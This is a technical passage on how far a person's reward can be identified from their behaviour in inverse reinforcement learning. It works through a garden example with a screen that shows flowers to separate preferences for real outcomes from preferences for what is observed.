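Soft-optimal choices show how strong preferences are, so one might expect them to leave much less open. Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much remains when the reward f(s,a) may depend on both the state and the action. Their Theorem 1 starts with a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that gives each state a number. There is then exactly one reward under which π is soft-optimal and v(s) is the value of each state:

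f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

The formula comes from rearranging the equations for soft-optimal choice. They imply that Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s), while Q(s,a) is also the present reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Writing v for V and solving for the reward gives f. It remains to check that a person with this reward really does assign the value v(s) to each state. If v is the value function, the value of a state should equal

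λ log Σ exp( (v(s) + λ log π(a|s))/λ ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s),

with the sums over actions, and the last term is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Cao and colleagues show that no other value function satisfies the equation, by proving that the gap between it and v can be neither positive nor negative in any state.

In the two-state garden with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a person with the outcome reward moves to G with probability 0.858 and to B with probability 0.142, whichever state they are in. Here are three of the rewards that produce this behaviour:

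| Chosen values v(G), v(B) | In G, go to G | In G, go to B | In B, go to G | In B, go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.77, 9.77 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | −0.08 | −0.98 | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| 0, 1 | −0.08 | −1.88 | 0.92 | −0.88 |

The people described by the three rows all behave identically. The top row is the outcome reward. The middle row describes someone for whom both states are equally good, but who finds it more unpleasant to move to the bare garden than to the flowering one. In the bottom row, the bare garden has the higher value, but the person still leaves it for the flowering one about six times as often as they stay.

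Cao and colleagues also explain the size of the ambiguity set by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value v(s) for each state. The garden has four unknown rewards and two independent observed probabilities, so two numbers are free.

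Many algorithms fix the free numbers implicitly. Cao and colleagues note that a popular family of methods, based on maximum entropy, sets choice probabilities proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward. This amounts to choosing a constant v, as in the middle row, which treats the person as not looking ahead.

Subtracting one of these rewards from another cancels the log π terms and leaves a potential-shaping term averaged over the next state. For a soft-optimal person whose reward depends on states and actions, shaping is therefore the only ambiguity. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002 for models of dynamic discrete choice. This result does not hold for strict maximisers. In the garden, for example, raising the reward of G from 1 to 100 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, although no potential accounts for the change in reward.

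Since n numbers are free, n further facts can fix them. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, which Kang calls the anchor action. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Assuming the anchor's rewards always yields one definite reward, even if the assumption is false. If an observer of the garden assumes that moving to B has a reward of zero in both states, the reward for moving to G is 0.9 in both. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly describes the person as liking the move to G rather than having the flowers.

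Another way to fix the free numbers is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, which often works but not always. Kang's condition is that the state reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential has a shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state. Cao and colleagues describe environments that fail this condition because they run in a fixed cycle. Suppose summer follows winter and winter follows summer, whatever the person does. Adding 1 to the reward of every summer state and subtracting 1/γ, about 1.11, from that of every winter state has no effect on behaviour, because after discounting the changes cancel over each summer and the winter after it. An observer can learn what the person likes to do in summer but not whether they like summer, because nothing the person does makes summer come sooner.

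### Comparing one ambiguity with another

Skalse and colleagues give a general way to compare these results. They treat a source of data as a function f that maps each reward to the behaviour it would produce. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the invariance partition of f is the division of all rewards into these groups. With unlimited data, the observer can identify the group that contains the person's reward, and that group is the ambiguity set.

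Anything we compute from the reward is also a function, g, with its own partition. Skalse and colleagues call f "no more ambiguous than" g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Every reward in the ambiguity set then gives the same value of g, so it doesn't matter which one we use to compute it. For example, a soft-optimal policy is no more ambiguous than the set of optimal policies in the same environment, so someone who only wants an optimal policy there can use any reward that fits the soft-optimal policy. The reverse is false, because the set of optimal policies doesn't show how strong the preferences are.

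Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the observer wants to know. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) points out that understanding the person's motives requires knowing the preferences the person really has.

Rewards here can depend on the next state, which allows S′-redistribution, a change to the rewards for different next states that keeps their average the same. Suppose planting succeeds 80 per cent of the time. One gardener gets 1 if the flowers come up and 0 if they don't. Another gets 0.5 if they come up and 2 if they don't. Both get 0.8 on average from planting, so both plant equally often, although the second prefers it to fail. This ambiguity doesn't arise for an observer who considers only state rewards, because those don't depend on the next state.

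Three of the theorems by Skalse and colleagues cover the kinds of behaviour discussed so far. Theorem 3.2 concerns a person who chooses optimally and who, when several actions are equally good, takes each of them some of the time. Rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy in such a person if and only if there is a function Ψ on the states such that

Σ T(s′|s,a) [ R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

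with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the value function under R₂, and one can choose it freely. The average rewards of the optimal actions then follow from it, while those of the other actions can be anything lower. In the two-state garden with state rewards, a person who always goes to G reveals that R(G) > R(B) and nothing else. The constant reward no longer fits, because someone who was indifferent would sometimes go to B.

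Theorem 3.3 concerns soft-optimal people, and also Boltzmann-rational ones. R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy if and only if, for some potential Φ,

Σ T(s′|s,a) R₂(s,a,s′) = Σ T(s′|s,a) [ R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] for all s and a.

In words, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution.

A policy specifies what the person would do in every state, but a record of behaviour contains only states that the person can reach. Theorem 3.4 therefore takes as data the probabilities of whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions from the start. The equation of Theorem 3.3 then needs to hold only for reachable states s, and rewards elsewhere can take any value. Skalse and colleagues call this freedom a mask of unreachable transitions. A transition is a state, an action and a next state, and it is unreachable if it lies on no possible path from the start.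 Trajectories thus determine the reward up to potential shaping, redistribution and this mask.

The trajectories of a person who acts optimally are compatible with even more reward functions. If the person could pave over the garden but never does, the paved garden could have any reward too low to make paving worthwhile.

All these results assume finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends them to very general spaces, including continuous ones, for problems with a fixed number of steps. In a continuous space, an exact state, such as a tulip exactly 31.4 centimetres tall, may have probability zero even though the person can come as close to it as they like. The theorem therefore replaces reachability with null sets, which are sets of states and actions that occur with probability zero. Two rewards give a soft-optimal person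 the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and changes on null sets. All soft-optimal people in the same environment have the same null sets, whatever their rewards, so the data cannot cover those states and actions for any of them.

### Where the flowers and the view fit in

The two-state garden has hardly any of these ambiguities. Suppose an observer knows that λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, considers only state rewards, and sees the person move to G about 6.05 times as often as to B. Then

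R(G) − R(B) = (λ/γ) log 6.05 = 1.

Redistribution does not arise here, because a shaping term can be a state reward only if it has the same value whether the agent moves to G or to B. This requires Φ(G) = Φ(B), and such a potential only adds a constant to the reward. By the usual standard, the observer has therefore identified the reward as completely as possible. However, the outcome reward and the observation reward both give 1 to G and 0 to B, so the observer has learned that α + β = 1 but not how this total divides between α, the weight on the flowers, and β, the weight on the view.

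The question reappears when the reward also has to cover S, the bare garden behind a screen that shows flowers. With B set to zero, the ambiguity set consists of all rewards of the form

R(G) = 1, R(S) = x, R(B) = 0,

where x can be any number. The outcome reward has x = 0 and the observation reward has x = 1. A person who cares equally about the flowers and the view has x = 0.5, and one who hates being fooled might have x = −3. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, f is the record from the two-state garden and g is the difference R(G) − R(S). Since the same f is compatible with every value of g, the record is too ambiguous to answer the question.

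Potential shaping cannot explain this ambiguity. It preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, but a person with the outcome reward and a person with the observation reward act differently when a screen is available. Shaping also changes the reward in states the person visits, but these two reward functions agree on all of those states.

Replacing an observation reward r with its pullback Or is closer to redistribution, which also replaces something random with its average. However, r and Or have equal returns under every policy in any environment with the same observation kernel, including one with a screen. The difference that matters is between Or and the outcome reward u, which differ only in S. Whether this difference counts as redistribution depends partly on where the reward is attached. Skalse and colleagues count any change to the reward for a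 transition of probability zero as redistribution, since it cannot affect an average. The difference would therefore count if the reward for the screen were attached to the move into S rather than to being in S. Under either classification, nobody in the two-state garden can make that move.

The most similar reason is the mask of unreachable transitions. Cao and colleagues also point out that nobody can identify the reward of a state the person cannot get to, because there are no choices there to learn from. Usually the rewards of the other states don't suggest a value for the missing one. If the garden might one day contain a pond, for example, the rewards on G and B don't tell an observer what the pond is worth. With the screen, an observer can infer the missing value from either hypothesis about the person. If the reward depends only on what the person sees, then R(S) = R(G), since the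 view is the same. If it depends only on the world part, then R(S) = R(B), since the garden is bare in both. Either assumption removes the mask in this example and identifies the reward on all three states up to a constant, but the two rewards differ. Restricting what the reward can depend on removes shaping from the two-state garden, but here it requires the observer to assume whether the reward depends on the view or the world, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

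States out of reach can differ from the recorded ones in the person's eyesight alone. The person who misperceives the garden 40 per cent of the time gets 3 for seeing flowers and −2 for seeing a bare garden. On average, these rewards match the outcome reward, which is 1 for flowers and 0 for a bare garden. The person can reach both kinds of garden, so a mask that listed only plants would be empty. But the state also includes the person's eyes, and the record contains no state in which they wear glasses that correct the errors. With those glasses, the observation reward would be 3 for flowers and −2 for a bare garden, a difference of 5, while the outcome reward would still be 1 and 0.

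Collecting more of the same data does not help to distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the α and β of the garden. They prove that the changes in the weights that leave behaviour unaffected are exactly those along which the best achievable value, including the bonus for randomness, has no curvature, and that these directions are the same whatever the true weights are. In the two-state garden the two features are equal in every state, so raising α and lowering β by the same amount is such a change. Their main result is that the squared error of the estimated weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They measure that error by the same curvature, so a change that leaves behaviour unaffected adds nothing to it. As n grows, the estimate of α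 + β improves at this rate, but α − β remains as uncertain as it was before any data were collected.

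## Which environments tell the two rewards apart

More data from the two-state garden will never show whether the person cares about the flowers or the view, but data from a different environment might. For that, the person's choices in the new environment must reveal the rewards of its states, and in some of those states the view must not match the garden.

### When choices reveal the rewards of states

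Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an observer may fail to identify a reward. Representational unidentifiability is what no environment can remove. Multiplying a state reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment, because it changes only the reward's scale and zero point. Representational unidentifiability also includes constant rewards, which fit any optimal behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two rewards describe different preferences but both fit the behaviour in the environments observed so far.

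To see which kind applies to the garden, we can rescale each reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they agree after this rescaling. On the states G, S and B, the outcome reward is (1, 0, 0) and the observation reward is (1, 1, 0), so their optimal policies differ in some environment. On G and B alone, both rewards are (1, 0), so an observer who leaves S off the list of states would see no ambiguity.

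For soft-optimal people, Cao and colleagues give an exact condition on pairs of environments. All the rewards that fit a policy in one environment differ by shaping terms. If a reward fits the policies in two environments, it can differ from the true one only by a change that is a shaping term in both, with a potential w in the first and perhaps a different potential w̃ in the second:

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every state s and action a.

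The tildes mark the discount factor and transition probabilities of the second environment. The pair is value-distinguishing if this equation holds only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant. In that case, if two people have the same reward and each acts in a different one of the two environments, their policies together determine that reward up to a constant, even if it depends on actions as well as states. If no reward fits both policies, the two people have different rewards.

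Changing the discount factor is enough to tell the two rewards apart in the two-state garden. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a person with the outcome reward moves to G 71.1 per cent of the time. So does a person who is indifferent between the gardens but gets a reward of 0.9 from the act of moving to G. If γ drops to 0.5, the first person moves to G only 62.2 per cent of the time, because the flowers come a step later and are discounted more. The second person is rewarded immediately, so they still move to G 71.1 per cent of the time.

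The definition is hard to check directly because it covers every possible pair of potentials. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with a rank calculation. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γTₐ and I − γ̃T̃ₐ side by side, where Tₐ and T̃ₐ hold the transition probabilities under that action in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, and the two environments are value-distinguishing exactly when its rank is 2n − 1.

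An observer who considers only state rewards may need just one environment to identify the reward. Kang's condition is that every non-constant potential has a shaping term that differs between actions somewhere. Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues gives the same condition in terms of transition matrices: when one action's matrix is subtracted from each of the others and the differences are stacked, the result must have rank n − 1. Rolland and colleagues find the same condition when the reward may depend on actions and two people differ only in their discount factors. A second discount factor therefore identifies a general reward in exactly those environments where one person's behaviour identifies a state reward.

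Corollary 4 is easier to apply. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them depending on the action, or if a chain of such links joins them. If moves always succeed, the state reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The person's choice frequencies at each link give the difference in value between two states. Combining these differences along chains of links gives the values of all states up to a constant, and the rewards follow from the values. The same result holds for uncertain moves if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Without enough such actions, the reward may not be identifiable even if all states are linked. For example, if the wind alone decides what grows, every garden may be linked to every other, but the person makes no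 choices from which to infer the reward.

Every state in the garden leads to every other, so they are all linked. This would change if the person didn't control the screen. Suppose a landlord puts the screen in front of the bare garden every winter, and each summer the person chooses between G and B. The person spends half of their time in S but never chooses between S and another state, so S has no link to the other two. People with the outcome reward and people with the observation reward then choose G equally often.

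Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the full reward if the state includes a variable that develops on its own, unaffected by the person's actions or by anything else in the state. The weather is one such variable. A preference for one kind of weather never affects a choice, just as a preference for one season never does when the seasons follow a fixed cycle.

The flowers can be such a variable. Suppose they grow in a public park, and the person can only decide whether to look out of the window. Someone who cares only about the park being in flower has no reason to prefer looking or not looking, and does each half of the time. Someone who cares about seeing the flowers looks more often when the park is in flower. The observer can therefore tell these two people apart. If someone cares about both, the observer can measure the weight they put on seeing the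 flowers, but can never measure the weight they put on the park being in flower.

### Where the two kinds of reward overlap

Suppose the observer has identified the state reward on all reachable states, up to a constant, and wants to know whether it is an outcome reward or an observation reward. Some rewards are both, and a graph shows which ones.

When each state produces exactly one observation, we can draw a graph with a dot for each world part and each observation, and a line for each reachable state joining its world part to its observation. If a reward can be written both as u(w) and as r(o), the two ends of every line have the same value, because both equal the reward of that state. The value is therefore constant on each connected piece of the graph. Conversely, assigning any one value to each piece gives a reward that can be written both ways.

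If the graph is connected, only constant rewards are both outcome rewards and observation rewards. The observer's unknown constant does not change this, because adding a constant to either kind of reward gives another of the same kind. Any state reward that is not constant therefore fits at most one of the two hypotheses. If the graph has several pieces, a reward that is constant within each piece but differs between pieces fits both hypotheses, and no amount of data from that environment can tell them apart.

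When only G and B are reachable, one line joins "in flower" to the sight of flowers and another joins "bare" to the sight of a bare garden, so the graph has two pieces. If S is also reachable, it adds a line from "bare" to the sight of flowers, which joins the two pieces.

Ordinary shutters can connect the graph without a trick screen. When the person closes them, a flowering garden and a bare one look equally dark, so the two new states link darkness to both "in flower" and "bare". People with an observation reward are indifferent between the two gardens when the shutters are closed, whereas people with the outcome reward still prefer the flowering one. Both shuttered states have to be reachable. If the shutters closed only on a flowering garden, darkness would be linked only to "in flower", and the graph would stay in two pieces. Preferring the shuttered garden to the bare one would then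 not tell the two rewards apart, because the person might simply like the dark.

With k kinds of garden, each with its own view, the graph starts in k pieces. A new state can join at most two of them, so connecting them all takes at least k − 1 more reachable states. With fewer, whether the observer can tell the two rewards apart may depend on what the person likes. Suppose the person can plant roses, plant tulips or leave the soil bare, and the only screen shows roses. If the person prefers roses to bare soil, the observer can learn whether they want the roses or the sight of them. But tulips and the sight of tulips remain a separate piece, so if the person likes tulips and is indifferent between roses and bare soil, both hypotheses fit.

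*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The theorem concerns the differences in discounted feature totals between pairs of trajectories that are possible in an environment. If a second environment allows differences that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, then even unlimited feedback in the first leaves some wrong weights that the second would rule out. In the two-state garden, every trajectory contains as much flowering as sight of flowers, so every difference in (flowering, sight of flowers) is a multiple of (1, 1). A visit to S adds the sight without the flowering, which is (0, 1) and not a multiple of (1, 1).

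This theorem covers feedback in which the person compares trajectories, corrects them or stops them partway, as well as demonstrations. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the weights more than unlimited demonstrations do. In the two-state garden, however, comparisons reveal only α + β, just as demonstrations do, because no trajectory includes S.

### The garden with a screen

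The two rewards predict different choices once a soft-optimal person can reach S. The table uses γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Its last column describes a person who weights the fact and the sight equally (α = β = 0.5).

| Available states | Move to | Outcome reward | Observation reward | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and B | G | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| | B | 28.9% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| G, S and B | G | 55.2% | 41.6% | 48.9% |
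| | S | 22.4% | 41.6% | 31.2% |
| | B | 22.4% | 16.9% | 19.9% |

To compare the first two columns, an observer can use Bayes' rule to update the odds between the hypotheses after each choice. A move to S multiplies the odds of the observation reward over the outcome reward by 1.85, and a move to G or B divides them by 1.33. The factor is the same for G and B because both hypotheses predict the same ratio of moves to G to moves to B.

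If the outcome reward is true, the logarithm of the odds in its favour rises by about 0.081 per choice on average, so an observer who starts with even odds needs about 57 choices on average to reach 100 to 1. If the observation reward is true, the observer needs about 51 choices to reach the same odds in its favour.

The observer also doesn't need to know λ. However random the person's choices are, the outcome reward predicts equal numbers of moves to S and B, while the observation reward predicts equal numbers to S and G. The test assumes that the person knows the screen isn't a real garden, since someone who mistakes it for one may choose S even if they care only about flowers.

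The observer also has to be able to tell G from S, and cannot do so from a recording of the person's view alone. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, study a machine that has to work out the hidden states of a system, such as a lock, from its own actions and observations. They construct two systems in which aliased states lead to different places, but every sequence of actions produces the same observations with the same probabilities, so the machine cannot work out from such data which system it is in. In the garden, G and S look alike and offer the same moves, so an observer who saw only the person's view and actions would treat them as one state. This observer would notice that the person prefers one of two seemingly equivalent moves, and might conclude that the person enjoys the move itself.

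### People who value both

The condition that separates the two pure rewards also lets the observer identify both parts of a mixed reward, each up to a constant. Suppose the state reward is u(w) + r(o), and a second pair, u′ and r′, gives the same state reward up to a constant. Then u − u′ equals r′ − r plus a constant in every reachable state. The left side depends only on the world part and the right side only on the observation, so this difference is both an outcome reward and an observation reward. In a connected graph it must be constant, so u and u′ differ only by a constant, as do r and r′.

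In the garden, the two weights follow directly from the shares of moves to each state:

α = (λ/γ) log( share of G / share of S ),

β = (λ/γ) log( share of S / share of B ).

In the last column of the table, both are 0.5. An observer who does not know λ still learns the ratio of α to β.

Rolland and colleagues extend their rank calculation to weighted sums of features by adding a column for each feature. Their theorem requires linearly independent features, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The fact and the sight meet this requirement once S is reachable, but not while only G and B are, because the two features then have the same values everywhere.

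Not every preference is a mixture of this kind. Some people may want to see real flowers, and place no value on a garden they don't see or a convincing picture of one on a screen. The next table compares this preference with the two pure rewards.

| State | Outcome reward | Observation reward | Reward for seeing real flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, shutters open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S, a screen in front of a bare garden | 0 | 1 | 0 |
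| B, shutters open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flowering garden, shutters closed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare garden, shutters closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This person behaves exactly like someone with the outcome reward in an environment with the screen but no shutters, and like someone with the observation reward in an environment with shutters but no screen. The graph is connected in both environments, and the observer reaches a definite but wrong conclusion in each.

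An environment with all five states corrects the mistake. Under any mixture of the two rewards, a real garden is worth more than a bare one by the same amount, whether the person sees flowers in both cases or closed shutters in both cases. For someone who wants to see real flowers, the difference is 1 when they see flowers and 0 when they see shutters, so no mixture fits. Ruling out the observation reward is therefore not enough to show that the person has the outcome reward.

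A person who hates being fooled shows a similar problem. If G is worth 1, B is worth 0 and S is worth −3, the formulas give α = 4 and β = −3, which describes someone who loves having flowers but dislikes looking at them. These values fit every choice in the three-state garden, but they also predict that behind closed shutters the person would value a flowering garden 4 more than a bare one. If the person objects to the deception itself, the difference may be only 1.

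### Changes that do not help

If each kind of garden has its own view and no two kinds share one, the outcome reward and the matching observation reward are the same function on the reachable states. Poorer soil, slower plants or a less patient gardener may change what the person does, but the change is the same under both rewards. This holds even for value-distinguishing pairs. Lowering γ to 0.5 separated the person who values a flowering garden from the one who enjoys moving to it, but the person who values the garden and a person who values its view both move to G 62.2 per cent of the time.

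A deadline does not help either, although it can make a reward that depends on actions identifiable from a single environment. Cao and colleagues consider a person who plans for a fixed number of steps, with the same reward at each step and a final reward that the observer knows. Fewer future rewards remain as the deadline approaches, so the observer can use changes in behaviour to separate the value of the present from the value of the future. Two steps are enough for this in the two-state garden, but they give the observer no information about S.

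Some algorithms are designed to learn a reward that transfers to new environments. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, for example, trains a classifier to distinguish the person's moves from those of an artificial imitator, and trains the imitator to make moves that the classifier mistakes for the person's. The classifier's score consists of a reward for the state, which is meant to be kept, and a shaping term, which is meant to be discarded. Kang shows that this recovers the reward only under four restrictions: the reward depends on the state alone, moves always succeed, the transitions connect and cover the states sufficiently, and the training reaches its exact equilibrium. The two-state garden can satisfy all four. The learned reward would then transfer to a garden with different soil, but not to one with a screen, because the algorithm has no data on S.

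### Noisy observations

When the same state can produce different observations, matrices take the place of the graph. Let P be the matrix with one row for each reachable state and one column for each world part, with a 1 where the state has that world part and 0 elsewhere. Outcome rewards are the vectors Pu, and the pullbacks of observation rewards are the vectors Or. By the standard formula for the intersection of two linear spaces, the rewards that are both form a space of dimension

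rank P + rank O − rank [P O],

where [P O] is the two matrices side by side. Constant rewards always belong to this space, so its dimension is at least 1. The two hypotheses separate when it is exactly 1, provided that the state reward is identifiable up to a constant. For deterministic observations, the formula gives the number of connected pieces in the graph.

The person who misperceives the garden 40 per cent of the time has two reachable states. P, O and [P O] all have rank 2, so the overlap has dimension 2 and every outcome reward has a twin. Letting the person put on glasses that reduce the error to 10 per cent adds two more states. P and O still have rank 2, but [P O] has rank 3, because no function of the garden alone can reproduce how often the person sees flowers with and without glasses. The dimension of the overlap therefore drops to 1.

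The twin that matched the outcome reward at 40 per cent gives 3 for seeing flowers and −2 for seeing a bare garden. At 10 per cent it averages 2.5 in the flowering garden and −1.5 in the bare one, a difference of 4 instead of 1. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a person wearing the glasses chooses the flowering garden over the bare one 97.3 per cent of the time if they have this reward, and 71.1 per cent of the time if they have the outcome reward. If the outcome reward is true, about ten such choices give, on average, odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. The observer does not need to know λ in advance, as long as the glasses leave it unchanged, because the choices made without glasses show how the person responds to a reward difference of 1.

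A small change in the noise also passes the rank test but is much less useful. If the glasses reduce the error only from 40 to 39 per cent, the twin acts as if the stakes were 1.1, and the observer needs about 5,600 choices. Cao and colleagues make the same point about value-distinguishing pairs. In practice, the equations must have only one solution and also be well conditioned, which means that small errors in the estimated frequencies do not cause large errors in the reward.

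The rank test assumes that all the states belong to one environment, in which the person can move between them. If the observer has separate records from two environments, they can identify the state reward in each only up to a separate constant, so they cannot tell whether the person is better off in one environment than in the other. This can hide the difference between the two hypotheses.

For example, suppose a person values roses at 2, tulips at 1 and bare soil at 0. They first live in a house with clear windows, where they can plant either flower or leave the soil bare. They then move to a house with tinted windows, which make roses look like tulips and tulips look like bare soil, and the lease requires them to plant one of the two flowers. In the second house, a person who values the flowers themselves gets 2 from roses and 1 from tulips, while a person who values the view gets 1 and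 0. Roses are worth 1 more than tulips to both people, so they behave identically in both houses. If they could choose between the windows, the person who values the view would prefer the clear ones and the other would be indifferent. Observing such choices fixes the unknown constant and separates the two rewards.

The glasses tell the two rewards apart even if the person has to wear them permanently from some date on. The outcome reward predicts the same difference between the two gardens before and after that date, while the twin predicts a fourfold increase in that difference.

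### People who always choose the best option

All these tests use the frequencies of soft-optimal choices. A person who always chooses optimally reveals less. With the observation reward, such a person is indifferent between G and S and may choose G every time, so a thousand choices of G over S do not refute the observation reward. Those choices would be evidence against it only if the observer knew that the person varies their choice between equally good options. A single choice of S over G does refute the outcome reward, because G is strictly better under that reward.

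To refute the observation reward, the observer can make real flowers come with a worse chance of seeing flowers. Suppose one option leads permanently to S. The other leads permanently to G with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. A person with an observation reward takes the second option only if

0.8 r(flowers) + 0.2 r(bare) ≥ r(flowers),

which means that r(bare) is at least r(flowers). If the same person also chooses G over B, r(flowers) is at least r(bare). The two values must then be equal, so the only observation reward that fits both choices is a constant one. As Amin and Singh show, no experiment can rule out a constant reward for someone who always chooses optimally, but few people would describe an indifferent person as caring about the view.

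The lowest probability of real flowers that the person accepts measures how much they care about the sight relative to the fact. A gamble that reaches G with probability p is worth p(α + β), and S is worth β. If neither weight is negative, the person switches from S to the gamble at p = β/(α + β). This threshold is 0 for someone who cares only about the fact, 1 for someone who cares only about the sight, and 0.5 for someone who cares equally about both.

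Amin and Singh use the same kind of gamble to identify any state reward that is not constant, assuming that the observer can set the transition probabilities freely. The observer first finds the best and worst states from direct choices between pairs of states, then uses gambles between those two to place every other state on the scale. Each answer halves the range of possible values for a state. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. Seven gambles are enough to place S within 0.01 on the scale from B to G. For a person who hates being fooled, S is the worst state, so the observer uses gambles between G and S to place B instead.

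Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can only build walls in a maze. In simulations with 100 squares and rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 on average. This happens because the agent may never go to a square with a small reward while a better one is near. In one of their examples, the agent always heads for square x in the first maze. A second maze shows that square y also has some value, and a third shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

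### Which hypotheses choices can refute

In the garden with a screen, a soft-optimal person's choices can refute every observation reward at once, because all observation rewards predict equal numbers of moves to G and S. Choices can never refute every state reward without also refuting every observation reward, because each observation reward produces the same behaviour as its pullback, which is a state reward.

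For any frequencies of moves to G, S and B from a single state in the garden, some state reward fits exactly. The observer can construct it by setting the difference in reward between any two of these three states to λ/γ times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies.

Evidence against all state rewards can come from comparing choices made in different states. Cao and colleagues prove that some state reward fits a soft-optimal policy if and only if there is a function v that satisfies

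λ log( π(a|s) / π(a₀|s) ) = γ Σ [ T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀) ] v(s′) for every state s and action a,

where a₀ is any fixed action and the sum runs over next states. These equations usually outnumber the unknown values of v, so many policies satisfy them for no v. In the garden, they require the person to choose each next state equally often wherever they are now. A person who finds moving tiring breaks this rule, because they stay in B more often than they go there from G.

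The observer can explain this by letting the reward depend on the action as well. In a single environment, every policy that gives each action a positive probability fits some reward of this kind, so no such policy can refute the whole class. This also makes the observation reward harder to refute. Suppose the person chooses G, S and B in the proportions that the outcome reward predicts. A defender of the observation reward can still say that the person enjoys the view from S as much as the view from G, but attaches a penalty of 0.9 to putting up a screen or keeping it there.

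A second environment, with γ lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, can test this explanation. The outcome reward predicts that the person chooses S and B 27.4 per cent of the time each. If the person instead values the view but dislikes using a screen, the dislike keeps its full weight because it is immediate, while the view comes later and loses some of its weight. They then choose S only 20.2 per cent of the time and B 30.1 per cent. Changing the discount factor could not separate the fact from the sight while only G and B were reachable, but with S available it can show whether the person avoids the screen because the garden behind it is bare or because they dislike using it.

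## When the person does not know the state

So far the person has always known which state they were in. In practice, people see part of the state and guess the rest. The person can avoid the screen because the garden behind it is bare only if they know it is bare. Someone who mistakes the screen for a window may choose it because they want real flowers.

### Acting on beliefs

The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) introduced earlier, with the person now in the place of the learner who sees only observations. The person keeps a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, they update it by Bayes' rule:

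b′(s′) = O(o|s′) Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s) / Z, with the sum over all states s,

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If only two states are possible, the rule is simpler. The odds between them are multiplied by how much more likely the observation is in one than in the other.

Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a person needs to remember only the current belief and the latest observation to choose well. They also show that the soft-optimal formula still applies when beliefs replace states. The value of an action is then the average reward under the belief, plus the discounted value of the beliefs that may follow.

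The pullback identity holds for this person too, because each observation still depends only on the current state, however the person chooses their actions. Once the person has seen flowers, they know today's observation reward r, but they may not know the pullback Or, which depends on a state they can't see. This doesn't affect their choices, because no action they take now can change today's reward, and the difference between the two rewards averages to zero before the observation arrives. A person with the reward r and a person with the reward Or therefore make the same choices.

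This argument uses the person's own probabilities, because those are the ones they plan with. Someone who wrongly thinks their window is clear plans as if their reward were the pullback through a clear window. An observer needs to know what the person believes, as well as the true state, to predict or interpret their choices.

### How a mistaken belief imitates a preference

Return to the garden with a screen, and let p be the person's credence that the screen is a window on a real garden in flower. The person knows that G is real, and nothing they see in S changes p, because a window and a screen would look the same. Let α be the weight on the outcome reward and 1 − α the weight on the observation reward. Moving to S then gives the sight of flowers for certain and real flowers with probability p, so the person values it at

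(1 − α) + αp = 1 − α(1 − p).

G is worth 1 and B is worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the odds of moving to S rather than B are

exp( 0.9 [(1 − α) + αp] ).

The observer gets one number from these odds and has two unknowns to fit to it.

| Person | α | p | Odds of S to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares equally about both, knows about the screen | 0.5 | 0 | 1.57 |
| Cares only about the fact, half convinced | 1 | 0.5 | 1.57 |
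| Cares only about the fact, fully deceived | 1 | 1 | 2.46 |
| Cares only about the sight | 0 | any | 2.46 |

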